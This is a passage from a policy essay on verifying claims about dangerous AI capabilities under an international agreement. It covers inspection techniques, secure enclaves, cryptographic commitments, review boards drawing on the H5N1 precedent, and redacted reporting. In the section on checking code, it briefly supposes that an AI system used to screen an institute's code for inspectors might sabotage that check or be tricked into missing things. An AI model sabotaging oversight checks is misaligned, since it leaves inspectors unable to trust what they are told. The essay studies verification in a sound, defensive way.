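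Experience in Washington also suggests which protections the agreement should contain. An instruction from officials was enough to stop CAISI from speaking publicly, without any change in the law, and its director lost his job in days. An agreement could give the inspectorate's head a fixed term and a budget that no single member can cut. It could also require the inspectorate to publish its verdict on whether each project stayed within its exemption, alongside the fixed-format report on every dangerous-capability evaluation. For the invented institute, the 45% and the inspectors' verdict would then be public, and neither its own government nor a rival could have them taken down.

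## Checking a claim without repeating the dangerous work

An inspector finds a claim in the invented institute's file that a new elicitation method raised a model's score on 200 network-intrusion tasks from 10% to 45%. She may check whether the staff ran the test as they described it, whether 45% is the right figure, and whether the work stayed within the exemption. An institute can pass one of these checks and fail another. It might run the test as described but on tasks so easy that the score means little, or report an accurate score while using the same project to build an intrusion tool.

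She could repeat the whole project with the institute's files, but then the inspectorate would have the method too. Several other techniques reveal less.

| Technique | What happens | Run as described? | Result right? | Within the exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log review | Inspectors read the records at the institute | Yes, if the records are genuine | Partly | Partly |
| Sample rerun | Staff repeat randomly chosen tasks in a sealed environment | Partly | Yes, for the score as measured | No |
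| Proxy tasks | The model attempts harmless tasks that need similar skills | No | Partly | No |
| Secure enclave | A locked-down computer runs the test and releases only the result | Yes | Partly | No |
| Cryptographic commitment | The institute publishes a code that fixes a document's contents | Only that the record is unchanged | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The institute proves one exact statement and reveals nothing else | Only what the statement covers | Only what the statement covers | Only what the statement covers |
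| Code review | Software or an auditor searches the institute's code for forbidden work | Partly | No | Mostly |

### Reading the logs at the institute

A log should show which model the staff ran, when each attempt began and ended, what the model did and whether it got in. Inspectors compare this with the declaration, which specified about ten attempts at each task, no retraining and at most 2,000 chip-hours. They also compare it with the chips' own usage records, because inventing a log is easier than making two separate records agree. If a typical attempt takes half a chip-hour, 2,000 attempts should account for about 1,000 chip-hours. If 400 of those attempts were invented, the usage records would fall about 200 chip-hours short. Staff could hide the gap by running the chips on something else, so a match is good evidence but not proof.

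At 20 minutes per transcript, one inspector could read a successful transcript for each of the 90 completed tasks in a working week, but reading all 2,000 attempts would take about four months. Inspectors therefore have to choose which transcripts to read.

They would read on site, with records of their access like those the OPCW keeps. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists further precautions from other industries, such as escorts and temporary accounts that expire automatically.

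### Rerunning a random sample

To check the logged results, inspectors can draw 20 of the 200 tasks at random and watch the staff run them again on computers with no outside connection. The staff load the method themselves, and the inspectors see only which tasks the model completes.

If 20 of the 200 results are false, the chance that a random draw of 20 tasks misses all of them is

180/200 × 179/199 × … × 161/181 ≈ 0.11

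so the inspectors find at least one false result with a probability of about 89%. The chance depends on how many results are false and how many tasks the inspectors check.

| False results among 200 | Chance of finding one, 20 checked | Chance of finding one, 50 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 41% | 77% |
| 20 | 89% | 99.8% |
| 40 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A sample of 20 will often miss a handful of false results, but so few matter less. Five invented successes would raise a true score of 42.5% to 45%, which wouldn't change how anyone treats the model. Twenty would raise a true score of 35% to the same 45%.

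An inspector who suspects exaggeration can limit her sample to the 90 tasks that the institute says the model completed. If 20 of those claims are false, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them 99.7% of the time. But a government building a weapon would want its model to look weak, so its false results would be among the 110 reported failures. Inspectors who don't know which way an institute might cheat should sample from both groups.

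Models do not behave identically every time, so a failed rerun doesn't prove fraud. Suppose genuine successes repeat in 90% of reruns, and an inspector reruns 20 of an institute's reported successes. If she treated a single failure as cheating, she would accuse an honest institute 88% of the time. If she instead asked questions only when five or more failed, an honest institute would face questions about 4% of the time, and one that had invented 20 of its 90 successes about 78% of the time.

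Inspectors can avoid the randomness of rerunning the model by replaying the logged commands on the same simulated network. If commands recorded as breaking in fail on replay, something in the record is wrong. Inspectors cannot tell from a replay whether the model wrote the commands, so they also need some live reruns.

The institute must commit to its results before it learns which tasks the inspectors have drawn. Otherwise it could correct the 20 logs they will check and leave the rest false.

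### Why a confirmed low score can still mislead

A rerun with the same weak elicitation would have confirmed the institute's old score of 10%. Low scores need deeper checking than high ones, even though high ones look more alarming, because a high score proves an ability but a low score does not rule it out.

How deeply outsiders can check depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access* proposes three levels:

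- **AL1:** testers can question the model and read its answers, but learn little about how the developer built it.
- **AL2:** testers also get a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and substantial information about it.
- **AL3:** testers can examine and retrain the whole model, and receive comprehensive information.

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for step changes or when a release decision depends on the result. In its view, these levels match the grades of "appropriate" access in the European Union's Code of Practice. The time evaluators get also matters. Some get more than 20 working days, but Britain's AI Security Institute and the evaluation organisation Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

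Deeper access gives a tester more to leak or misuse. Next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a malicious tester with a version that never refuses could use it to plan an attack. If the test is part of an agreement between rival governments, the tester may work for the other one. The level of access should therefore depend on the claim being checked. An inspector needs only to watch the answers while the staff apply their method to confirm the 45%. If the institute claimed that a model had no dangerous ability, AL3 would be easier to justify, and the inspector would also want to know how many hours the staff had spent on elicitation.

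### Harmless tasks and a mock warhead

Inspectors may be able to check part of the claim with a proxy task, which needs much the same skill as a dangerous one but produces nothing an attacker could use. The institute could build networks from software that exists nowhere else, plant flaws in them, and run the old and new methods while an inspector watches the scores. If the new method scores higher there too, the original claim becomes more believable, and the inspector learns nothing about flaws in real products.

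Nobody can know how well a proxy task predicts the result on the dangerous task without running both. The institute could run several models on both sets of tasks and show inspectors how closely the scores agree. A dishonest institute could choose proxies that support its claim, so the inspectorate should write some of them itself.

Arms-control specialists have used stand-ins to rehearse whole inspections. Britain and Norway wanted to know how a country without nuclear weapons could help check that another country had dismantled a warhead. They swapped their real roles, with Britain playing the inspector without nuclear weapons and Norway playing the nuclear-armed host. After a preparatory visit in December 2008, the British team monitored the dismantling of a notional warhead at a mock-up facility in Norway in June 2009. The UK government (2010) called the exercise the first field test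 of the two countries' information barriers.

An information barrier processes a measuring instrument's readings of a warhead in its container and passes only unclassified data to the inspector. The host has to be sure that the barrier leaks no classified data, and the inspector has to be sure that the host has not rigged it, so the two countries designed both prototypes together.

The exercise involved no real warhead, so it is better evidence about procedure than about whether a nuclear power would accept the equipment. Work on the barrier continued until 2015, according to *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* (2015). Students from countries including Russia and the United States also took part in exercises on how inspectors come to trust an inspection. That trust may be fragile, since FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that participants'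 confidence was easy to disrupt in a separate American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011.

### Tests inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, using keys that no software can extract, so even the computer's owner can't see the data. It plays the same role in a model test as an information barrier does in a warhead inspection. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer and an outside tester can use one.

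1. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is that it can switch the enclave off.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of all the software it is running, using a secret that the manufacturer built in. Both sides compare this with the fingerprint of the software they expected.
3. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the test, both over encrypted connections.
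4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either may hide parts of its own code if the hidden parts use only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whichever side the parties chose, and shuts down.

The non-profit OpenMined, which writes the software for these tests, ran a trial in 2024 with Anthropic and what was then Britain's AI Safety Institute. In place of secret material, they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took about 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took just over one minute, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the test.

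In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. MLCommons, a benchmark organisation, had kept these prompts in reserve and never run them on any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own confidential prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or answers.

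The protection had gaps. Google could not easily rebuild its software from public components, so AVERI had to accept some code it could not inspect. The test also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the fingerprint, so the testers had to trust Google for part of a check on Google's model.

Even a well-built enclave protects its users only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not conspire against them. AVERI could reasonably assume they wouldn't. A Chinese inspector might not trust two American companies that Washington could pressure, and an American inspector would have the same doubt about Chinese companies. Enclaves would therefore be easier to use between a company and its own country's testers than between rival governments, unless the rivals could agree on hardware they both trusted.

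Scale is another problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concluded in January that confidential tests needed significant efficiency gains before they could work for frontier models. Trask and colleagues now put the computing overhead below 5% and regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. But their test ran on a single H100 chip, and they accept that the largest models will need clusters of enclaves, which nobody has tried with a proprietary model. CAISI, the American testing centre, agreed in March to work with OpenMined on such methods, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026).

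The institute could load its tasks and method into an enclave, the developer could load its model, and the inspectorate would receive only the results. Network intrusion would be harder to test this way than written prompts, because the simulated networks would also have to run inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves might suit cybersecurity tests, since a model that altered its test environment would change the fingerprint and stop the run. However, the enclave could reliably report 90 successes even if all 200 tasks were trivial, so a network specialist would still have to read a sample of them.

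### What a commitment proves

Inspectors who arrive months after a test need to know that the staff have not rewritten the records. The institute can assure them with a cryptographic commitment. It runs each log through a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short code. Changing one character of the file changes the code completely, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the file. The institute sends the codes to the inspectorate when the test ends. If inspectors later ask for a log, they recompute its code and check that it matches the one they received.

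A separate code for each task lets inspectors open 20 logs and leave the other 180 sealed. The codes also commit the institute to its results before the random draw. The institute could compute one more code from the list of 200 codes and include it in its weekly message to the inspectorate without changing the message's length.

If the institute computed the code from its score alone, anyone could compute the code for every score from 0% to 100% and see which one matched. The institute can prevent this by adding a long random number to the document before computing the code. The institute could also submit codes for ten different accounts of the same test and later reveal whichever one suited it, so the inspectorate should accept exactly one code for each log.

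Anthropic publishes commitments of this kind for software vulnerabilities that its models have found. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that over 99% of those found by Claude Mythos Preview were still unpatched in April 2026. Publishing the details would therefore have helped attackers. By 2 November, Anthropic had listed 7,349 codes, each for one finding. An entry shows only the code and a date until Anthropic has told the software's maintainers. Anthropic then adds the severity, and names the project and the type of flaw once the disclosure period ends. When Anthropic publishes the details, readers can check them against the listed code.

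The dates are weaker evidence than the codes. They come from Anthropic's own records, and the company says a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the code. An outsider who had saved a copy of the ledger could show when an entry appeared. Under an agreement, the inspectorate would keep that copy.

A commitment also doesn't show whether the document is true, since a code for a mistaken finding looks like any other. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings from Anthropic's models and confirmed 6,009, so about 6% did not pass. Anthropic had reported another 3,225 directly to maintainers without this review, and warns that they may include false positives. Likewise, the institute could commit to 200 invented logs on the day of the test, and every code would match.

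### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden document has a particular property. In one common form, the prover runs an agreed program on secret data and produces a short file. Anyone can use the file to confirm that the program ran correctly and gave the stated output, but the file does not reveal the secret data.

Google published such a proof in March 2026, after its researchers found that a quantum computer could break the encryption behind most cryptocurrencies with far fewer resources than experts had thought. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this would take at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million of the most demanding operations. The researchers withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations the computer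 would carry out, to avoid helping attackers. But an unsupported claim could also do damage. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that an unscientific estimate can amount to an attack on a cryptocurrency, because the currency depends on public confidence.

Google's agreed program simulated a secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked every answer and counted the resources used. This check works much like the random sample of tasks. A circuit that gave wrong answers on one input in a thousand would have about a 1 in 8,300 chance of passing.

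The proof covered less than the headline claim because it applied only to a circuit for one step that the attack repeats many times. Google's estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could finish the attack in minutes depends on assumptions about future hardware that the program did not test. The proof was also only as reliable as the program. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm got a false proof past Google's original checker. Google has since repaired the checker and did not have to change its scientific claims. An inspectorate that accepts such proofs would need specialists in this kind of software as well as in the subject of the claim.

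Google's circuits stayed secret for 63 days, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*. Schrottenloher (2026) then published circuits with similar results in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. Each needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's version and about 11% fewer of the resource-intensive operations. According to Ivezic, the main technique was already visible in a paper Google's team had published the previous October.

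Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, has concluded that these proofs are the wrong strategy and that "we should just publish openly." According to Ivezic, Gidney thinks that announcing a hidden solution drew more attention to the problem than publishing it would have, and that knowing a solution existed helped other researchers. A proof also reveals whom criminals or spies could threaten to get the secret.

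This is one case, and Schrottenloher might have found the circuits without the proof, since the earlier paper was public. Two months of secrecy helped cryptocurrencies little, because they may need years to change their encryption. The same delay could help the invented institute more, since two months would be long enough if the model's developer can strengthen its safeguards in one.

The institute's simulated networks are programs, so the institute could in principle prove that its committed logs contain commands that break into 90 of its 200 committed networks. The proof would not show that the model wrote the commands or that the networks resemble real ones. Extending the proof to the model would take far more computing, because the prover has to account for every step of the model's calculation.

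### Checking what the staff did with the method

Inspectors also need to check whether the work stayed within the exemption. They have to look at the code to do this, because hardware records and test logs may not show whether the staff also wrote code for a forbidden purpose.

Scher suggests that an AI system could screen an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents, and give inspectors only the findings that matter for compliance. For example, it might report that a piece of code implements a new training method, without showing them the code. At the institute, it could look for signs of retraining while keeping the prompts hidden. Inspectors would have to make sure this screening happened every time, and that nobody could trick the system into missing something. They would also have to consider that the AI itself might sabotage the check.

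A resident auditor can notice things that no code review would catch, such as a new visitor or chips running at night. Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But an auditor who works at the institute every day would probably learn the method, so a dangerous-capability project with 11 staff and a 90-day schedule may be better served by a few unannounced visits from inspectors whom both sides have approved.

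The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets inspectors interview a facility's staff, and Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. At the institute, an inspector could ask each of the 11 people separately whether anyone outside the project had requested the method. But a prompting method may fit on a single sheet of paper, and the institute's records wouldn't show that someone had used it on a real network elsewhere. Evidence of that would have to come from a whistleblower, an intelligence service or the network's owner.

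## Who sits on a review board and why others should accept its rulings

Inspectors can confirm the invented institute's 45% score, but that doesn't settle who may see the method behind it. People have to estimate every quantity in the decision rule, and they will disagree. The institute may overrate the gains because it wants credit for its work. Its government might prefer that nobody else had the method, and a rival government would suspect the motives of both. An agreement could therefore let a review board decide who may see a hazardous finding, and when.

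The drafters have to decide who appoints the board, which skills and countries its members should represent, and whether members need security clearance. The drafters also need rules on conflicts of interest, voting, publishing members' names, appeals, and when rulings expire.

### Navaie's committee

For safety research in general, Navaie proposes that a committee of at least three people approve each restriction: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the knowledge involved is proprietary, but it must still include a named outsider if the research claims to reduce the risk of a catastrophic failure. When people will rely on a finding to deploy a model or make policy, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical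 experiments. The invented finding would probably need one, because the developer might change its safeguards in response.

The committee fills in and signs a five-part form, and should not approve a restriction if any part is missing. For the institute's method, the form might read as follows.

| Part of the form | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale | Mainly criminal groups, to break into company networks |
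| Plausibility and expected harm | Publication adds 9.5 points to the probability of a $200 million loss |
| Whether other measures would reduce the risk | Removing details would leave little of use; controlled access would work |
| Level on the disclosure ladder | L2, for vetted outsiders only |
| Date or condition for another look | In six months, or when the developer strengthens its safeguards |

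A public log records the restriction level, the review date, the categories of material withheld and the names of the people who signed. Anyone may object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the review date has passed. An objection leads to a second review by a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the original decision.

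Naming the members gives critics someone to hold responsible, but it also lets anyone trying to steal the method find out who has read it. Navaie sets no voting rule, so it is unclear what happens if the lead researcher disagrees with the other two members. People can appeal a decision to withhold a finding, but a researcher who sees no danger never has to convene a committee, and the paper is already public by the time anyone objects. To prevent this, an agreement would have to let the inspectorate or the model's developer request a review before publication.

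Navaie presents the whole code as a proposal that still needs validation. In a trial, two people scored published papers against the code and gave similar scores, but the trial did not test whether a committee would make good decisions.

### The American board and the bird flu papers

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on biological research that others could misuse, had to rule on two H5N1 bird flu papers in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin and Tokyo had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had commissioned and funded both projects, and it also managed the board. Ehrlich, a retired judge who represented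 the public on the board, recalls in *H5N1* (2014) that the papers reached White House security staff, who raised concerns with the health department, which then consulted the board.

According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, eight members began receiving copies by courier on 12 October, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the board soon joined them. After five and a half weeks, hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended a restriction before. In a statement carried by Lab Online's *US biosecurity board speaks out on H5N1 concerns*, the members said their recommendation was unanimous.

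The government passed the request to the journals on 20 December and promised to find a way to give full details to scientists with a legitimate need, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). Officials could not work out how to do this. In February, the World Health Organization held a closed meeting in Geneva, where the two scientists presented their work to an audience of mostly academic flu researchers. They explained that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which some people had not understood. The meeting recommended publishing both papers in full.

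The NIH reconvened the board on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. NIH director Francis Collins told members that no system for selective release could be set up quickly because of export controls, which the Dutch government had already invoked, and other countries' freedom-of-information laws. Withholding data might also damage a new international agreement to share flu samples. The board had to choose between full publication and none.

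NSABB members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, which used a less dangerous virus, and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and that the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority concluded from Fouchier's paper that his altered virus seemed as lethal as the natural strain, and doubted that existing surveillance could detect a highly contagious flu virus before it spread. Both groups wanted the government to build a secure way to share such findings with people who needed them.

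The members therefore disagreed mainly about a factual question, how dangerous the virus was. Paul Keim, the acting chair, said that even the 12 who voted to publish were uneasy about it. The first ruling had been unanimous, but every member had relied on manuscripts that left the danger unclear.

### Complaints about the agenda, the members and the secrecy

Two weeks after the vote, someone leaked a letter from Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises his complaints. He thought officials had designed the agenda to produce a reversal. He complained that nobody who worked on controlling H5N1 in the field had spoken, and that the classified security briefing had been close to useless. He also complained that the experts who explained how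 easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's ruling would affect their own laboratories. MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues* quotes him as saying that they "have a real conflict of interest".

CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports the reply from Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible. She said she had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting, could find no comment from Osterholm, and that he had not suggested other experts. She added that an official from the agriculture department and another from the World Health Organization had covered disease control, and that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough. She also argued that the board's own members were the impartial experts.

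Patterson's reply is fairly convincing on procedure but weaker on conflicts of interest. The NIH had paid for the research, ran the board and funded many of its members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted that the risk of offending his funder had crossed his mind, though he said he had followed his conscience and favoured publishing both papers. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded the work, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". None of this shows that anyone changed a vote, but outsiders could not rule it out.

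They also could not follow the discussion. Ehrlich accepts that the papers had to stay confidential, but writes that the secrecy produced false assumptions, inaccurate leaks and reporting errors. Members could not correct these because they had sworn to keep the proceedings confidential, and this damaged the board's credibility. A later US committee on research with pandemic risks kept even its membership secret from almost everyone outside the process, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. People have little reason to trust a ruling if they cannot see the evidence or find out who the members are.

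Ehrlich wanted to replace the board with a presidential commission that had its own staff and budget, could call its own meetings and could see security information. An agency that had funded the research under review would have only a limited part in the discussion. In Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, the security expert Steinbruner wanted to replace or supplement the board with mandatory oversight. A separate budget would make members more independent of the funder, but their advice would still have no legal force, which is the weakness mandatory oversight would address.

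The board also saw the work too late. The experiments fell within categories an expert panel had marked for close scrutiny in 2004, yet the board first reviewed them when the work was ready for publication. David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the discussion came at "the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". For an exempt AI project, the inspectorate could appoint the review board when the institute files its declaration, while members have no stake in a particular ruling.

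### IBBIS and the AI-designed toxins

In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI to generate alternative genetic codes for the poison ricin. They sent the sequences to four companies that make DNA to order and screen those orders for dangerous material. Nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025). The biosecurity lead of the White House's National Security Council advised the researchers that they probably shouldn't distribute their paper.

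Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues eventually published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* in 2025. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, they and the journal withheld some information and restricted access to the data and software. They asked a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), to run the tiered access and decide who had a legitimate reason to see the restricted material.

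This is much like the system the American board asked for in 2012, though it covers only one paper. It allowed the paper to be published in part, rather than in full or not at all. Mistakes should also matter less, because if IBBIS wrongly approves an applicant, one more person or laboratory has the material, whereas a wrong decision to publish gives it to everyone. IBBIS also judges a narrower question than the bird flu board did, because it can ask who an applicant is and what they want to do.

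Applicants will accept a refusal more readily if they know which criteria they did not meet. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends criteria that are transparent, defensible and consistently applied. Such criteria might not settle a request from a government laboratory that does both defensive and offensive work. IBBIS has authority only because the authors and the journal chose it as gatekeeper. A government that distrusted Microsoft or an American journal could reasonably distrust a gatekeeper they had picked, so rivals making an agreement would have to choose its gatekeeper jointly.

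### How many votes should release a finding?

Suppose five reviewers each hold a method that is too dangerous to publish. Each judges the danger honestly and independently, but wrongly favours release 10% of the time. If any one of them may publish alone, the chance that somebody does is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic reviewer decides the outcome, so the risk of a mistaken release rises with the number of people who can act alone, even if all of them mean well and are usually right. If release needs three of the five votes, the chance falls to

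10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

or 0.9%. If any one reviewer may block release, all five have to be wrong before a dangerous method gets out, which happens once in 100,000 cases. But the most cautious reviewer now decides. If each reviewer also wrongly opposes the release of a safe method 10% of the time, the board will withhold 41% of safe methods.

The best rule depends on what the two errors cost. By the earlier figures, publishing the institute's method loses a net $13 million, and publishing a safe method gains $0.5 million. The table applies these figures to ten methods, one of them dangerous. In the last column, the net loss is 100 times as large, as it might be in biology.

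| Votes needed to publish | Dangerous method published | Safe method withheld | Expected loss | Expected loss, 100 times the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% | $5.3m | $532m |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% | $1.1m | $106m |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | $0.15m | $11m |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% | $0.37m | $1.0m |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | $1.8m | $1.9m |

A simple majority is best for the network-intrusion method, and four of the five votes are best for the biological one. Requiring four votes becomes the better rule when a mistaken release would cost about $40 million, and requiring all five becomes worthwhile only above roughly $3 billion. On the bird flu board, 12 of the 18 votes cast, or two-thirds, were for Fouchier's paper, so a four-fifths rule would have stopped publication.

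These results depend heavily on the reviewers making mistakes independently. Suppose half of each reviewer's errors come from a misleading briefing that all five have heard. Each is still wrong 10% of the time, but a majority releases the dangerous method in about 5.1% of cases instead of 0.9%. Requiring all five votes barely helps, because a bad briefing misleads everyone. If Osterholm was right about the agenda, the bird flu board had this problem, and more members or a stricter vote would not have solved it. Reviewers who hear from different experts, and record an opinion before discussing the case, would make fewer shared mistakes.

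Members of a board set up by rival governments may also vote for their country's advantage. One member who always votes to publish raises the chance that a majority releases a dangerous method from 0.9% to 5.2%, and two such members raise it to 27%. Requiring more votes to publish reduces this risk but gives more power to a member who always votes to withhold. If publication needs four votes, one such member would make the board withhold 34% of safe methods. If each member has a veto, that member can block everything, including findings that embarrass his government.

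The unilateralist's curse also applies between countries. If institutes in five countries discover the same method, and each country has its own five-member board deciding by majority, the chance that at least one board wrongly releases the method is about 4.2%. One shared board would lower it to 0.9%. The governments could instead agree that none will publish what another has restricted, but this would give every government a veto over publication.

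### States without a seat and experts with a stake

The states that had given the researchers H5N1 samples feared they would not see the results, according to Ehrlich. Indonesian poultry farmers had faced financial ruin from the disease, and officials there saw redacting the paper as withholding it. An AI agreement would lead to similar complaints. Companies and hospitals in countries with no say in the decision may depend on networks that the institute's method can break into, and those countries would learn only that the method exists.

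The treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website would have 10 of the Executive Council's 15 members elected for equitable geographic representation. They would serve two-year terms, with half of the seats changing each year. The Council needs 10 members present and decides most matters by a majority, so six governments could settle a question for everyone. That may be acceptable for a budget, but the whole Council should not rule on individual findings, because each government that reads one adds to the risk of a leak. The Council could instead elect a pool of reviewers, including some from countries without a seat, and approve the criteria they apply. Countries outside the agreement could be promised early warnings about threats to their networks that leave out the method of attack.

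Most people who can judge a new elicitation method work for AI developers, government hacking units or institutes that compete with the one under review. A competitor might vote to withhold a result so it can publish first. But a board that excluded all of these people could not check what the institute told it.

The rules could let experts with a stake answer written questions, with their interests noted beside their answers, but allow only people without a stake to vote. The voters could include network defenders, statisticians, retired specialists and a judge. Only one or two experts need to read the method itself. The rest of the board can work from the threat model, the score and an account of how easily others could discover the method. In the Federation of American Scientists paper, Mingyan Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, which could also provide expertise, but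 the Chinese government would hardly consider them neutral.

Security clearance causes a similar difficulty. The American board heard a classified briefing because its members were advising their own government. A government is unlikely to clear a rival's citizens to hear what its spies know about criminal groups. An international board would therefore work mostly from unclassified evidence and have to treat any summary of secret intelligence as a claim by an interested party.

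### Can a board of insiders reassure a rival?

A rival government will worry less that the board misjudged the danger than that its ruling hides a weapons programme. A government with such a programme would welcome a ruling that the method is too dangerous to share. If the institute's own country appointed every board member, the ruling would not reassure the rival, however honest the members were.

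The problem is smaller if the board cannot control which findings the inspectorate sees. The rival would then rely on the inspectorate for evidence that the project stayed within its exemption, and on the board only to judge what should be published.

The rival government still needs some influence over who sits on the board, but if one of its own officials had a seat, that official would see at least part of a dangerous finding. It would be safer to let both governments strike names from a list of candidates from other countries, as parties to an arbitration sometimes do. The rules for the invented institute might be as follows.

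| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Appointment | The Council elects a pool of 20; each rival may strike five names; the inspectorate draws five of the rest by lot |
| Skills | Two network defenders, a testing specialist, a statistician and a judge |
| Countries | No more than one member from each, and none from the institute's country or its main rival |
| Clearance | Vetting by the inspectorate; only the testing specialist reads the method, at the institute |
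| Conflicts | No vote for anyone who has worked for the institute, the developer or a competitor in the past three years |
| Vote | Three of five to widen access; four of five for biological findings |
| Names | The pool is public; the five names stay secret until the ruling expires |
| Reasons | A five-part form, with a public log entry |
| Appeal | Five new members, on request from the institute, the developer or a member government, within 14 days and before any release |
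| Expiry | Six months, after which the board must renew, loosen or end the restriction |

The lottery needs a separate list for each skill, or it could pick five judges. Even then, if the rivals strike all the best specialists, those left may not understand the method well. The inspectorate could let the board send written questions to the people struck from the list.

The names of the five people who sat on a case stay secret for six months, to protect them from bribery and threats while the method is dangerous. This reduces accountability only slightly, because critics then learn the names and can compare the ruling with events. If the board predicted that criminals would not discover the method and they did, critics could find the mistake in the log. Over several years, these records would give a sceptical government evidence about the board that it could not get from a list of members'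 qualifications.

The expiry rule needs to cover cases where the board does not act. If the restriction lapsed, a dangerous method could be published because the board neglected the case, but if it continued indefinitely, a government could keep a finding secret by delaying meetings. The restriction could instead continue for one more month while five new members take over the case, with the missed deadline recorded in the public log.

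## Publishing a redacted report

Suppose the review board lets the public see the invented institute's 45% figure but not the method behind it. The institute then has to cut its full report down to a public version. That version must still give readers reason to believe the 45% beyond their trust in the institute, which is harder than removing the dangerous passages.

For each cut, the institute should tell readers what kind of material it removed, why, who compared the redacted version with the full one, and what readers can no longer check. Authors have the least reason to include the last item, because it shows where the report might be wrong, but it is the one a sceptical government most needs in order to know what to ask the inspectorate.

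### Details a reader needs

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society, and think it would be fairly easy to extend the standard to cyberattack. Its 28 criteria cover six subjects:

- the threat: what misuse the test relates to, which scores would be evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and a sample question;
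- the test: the number of questions, how testers scored the answers, and who wrote and checked the answer key;
- elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards in place, and what testers did to draw out its best performance;
- performance: average or best scores, a margin of error, and results under other test conditions;
- a baseline: how people did on the same test, or why nobody made the comparison;
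- interpretation: the overall conclusion, what would have overturned it, and any notable disagreements.

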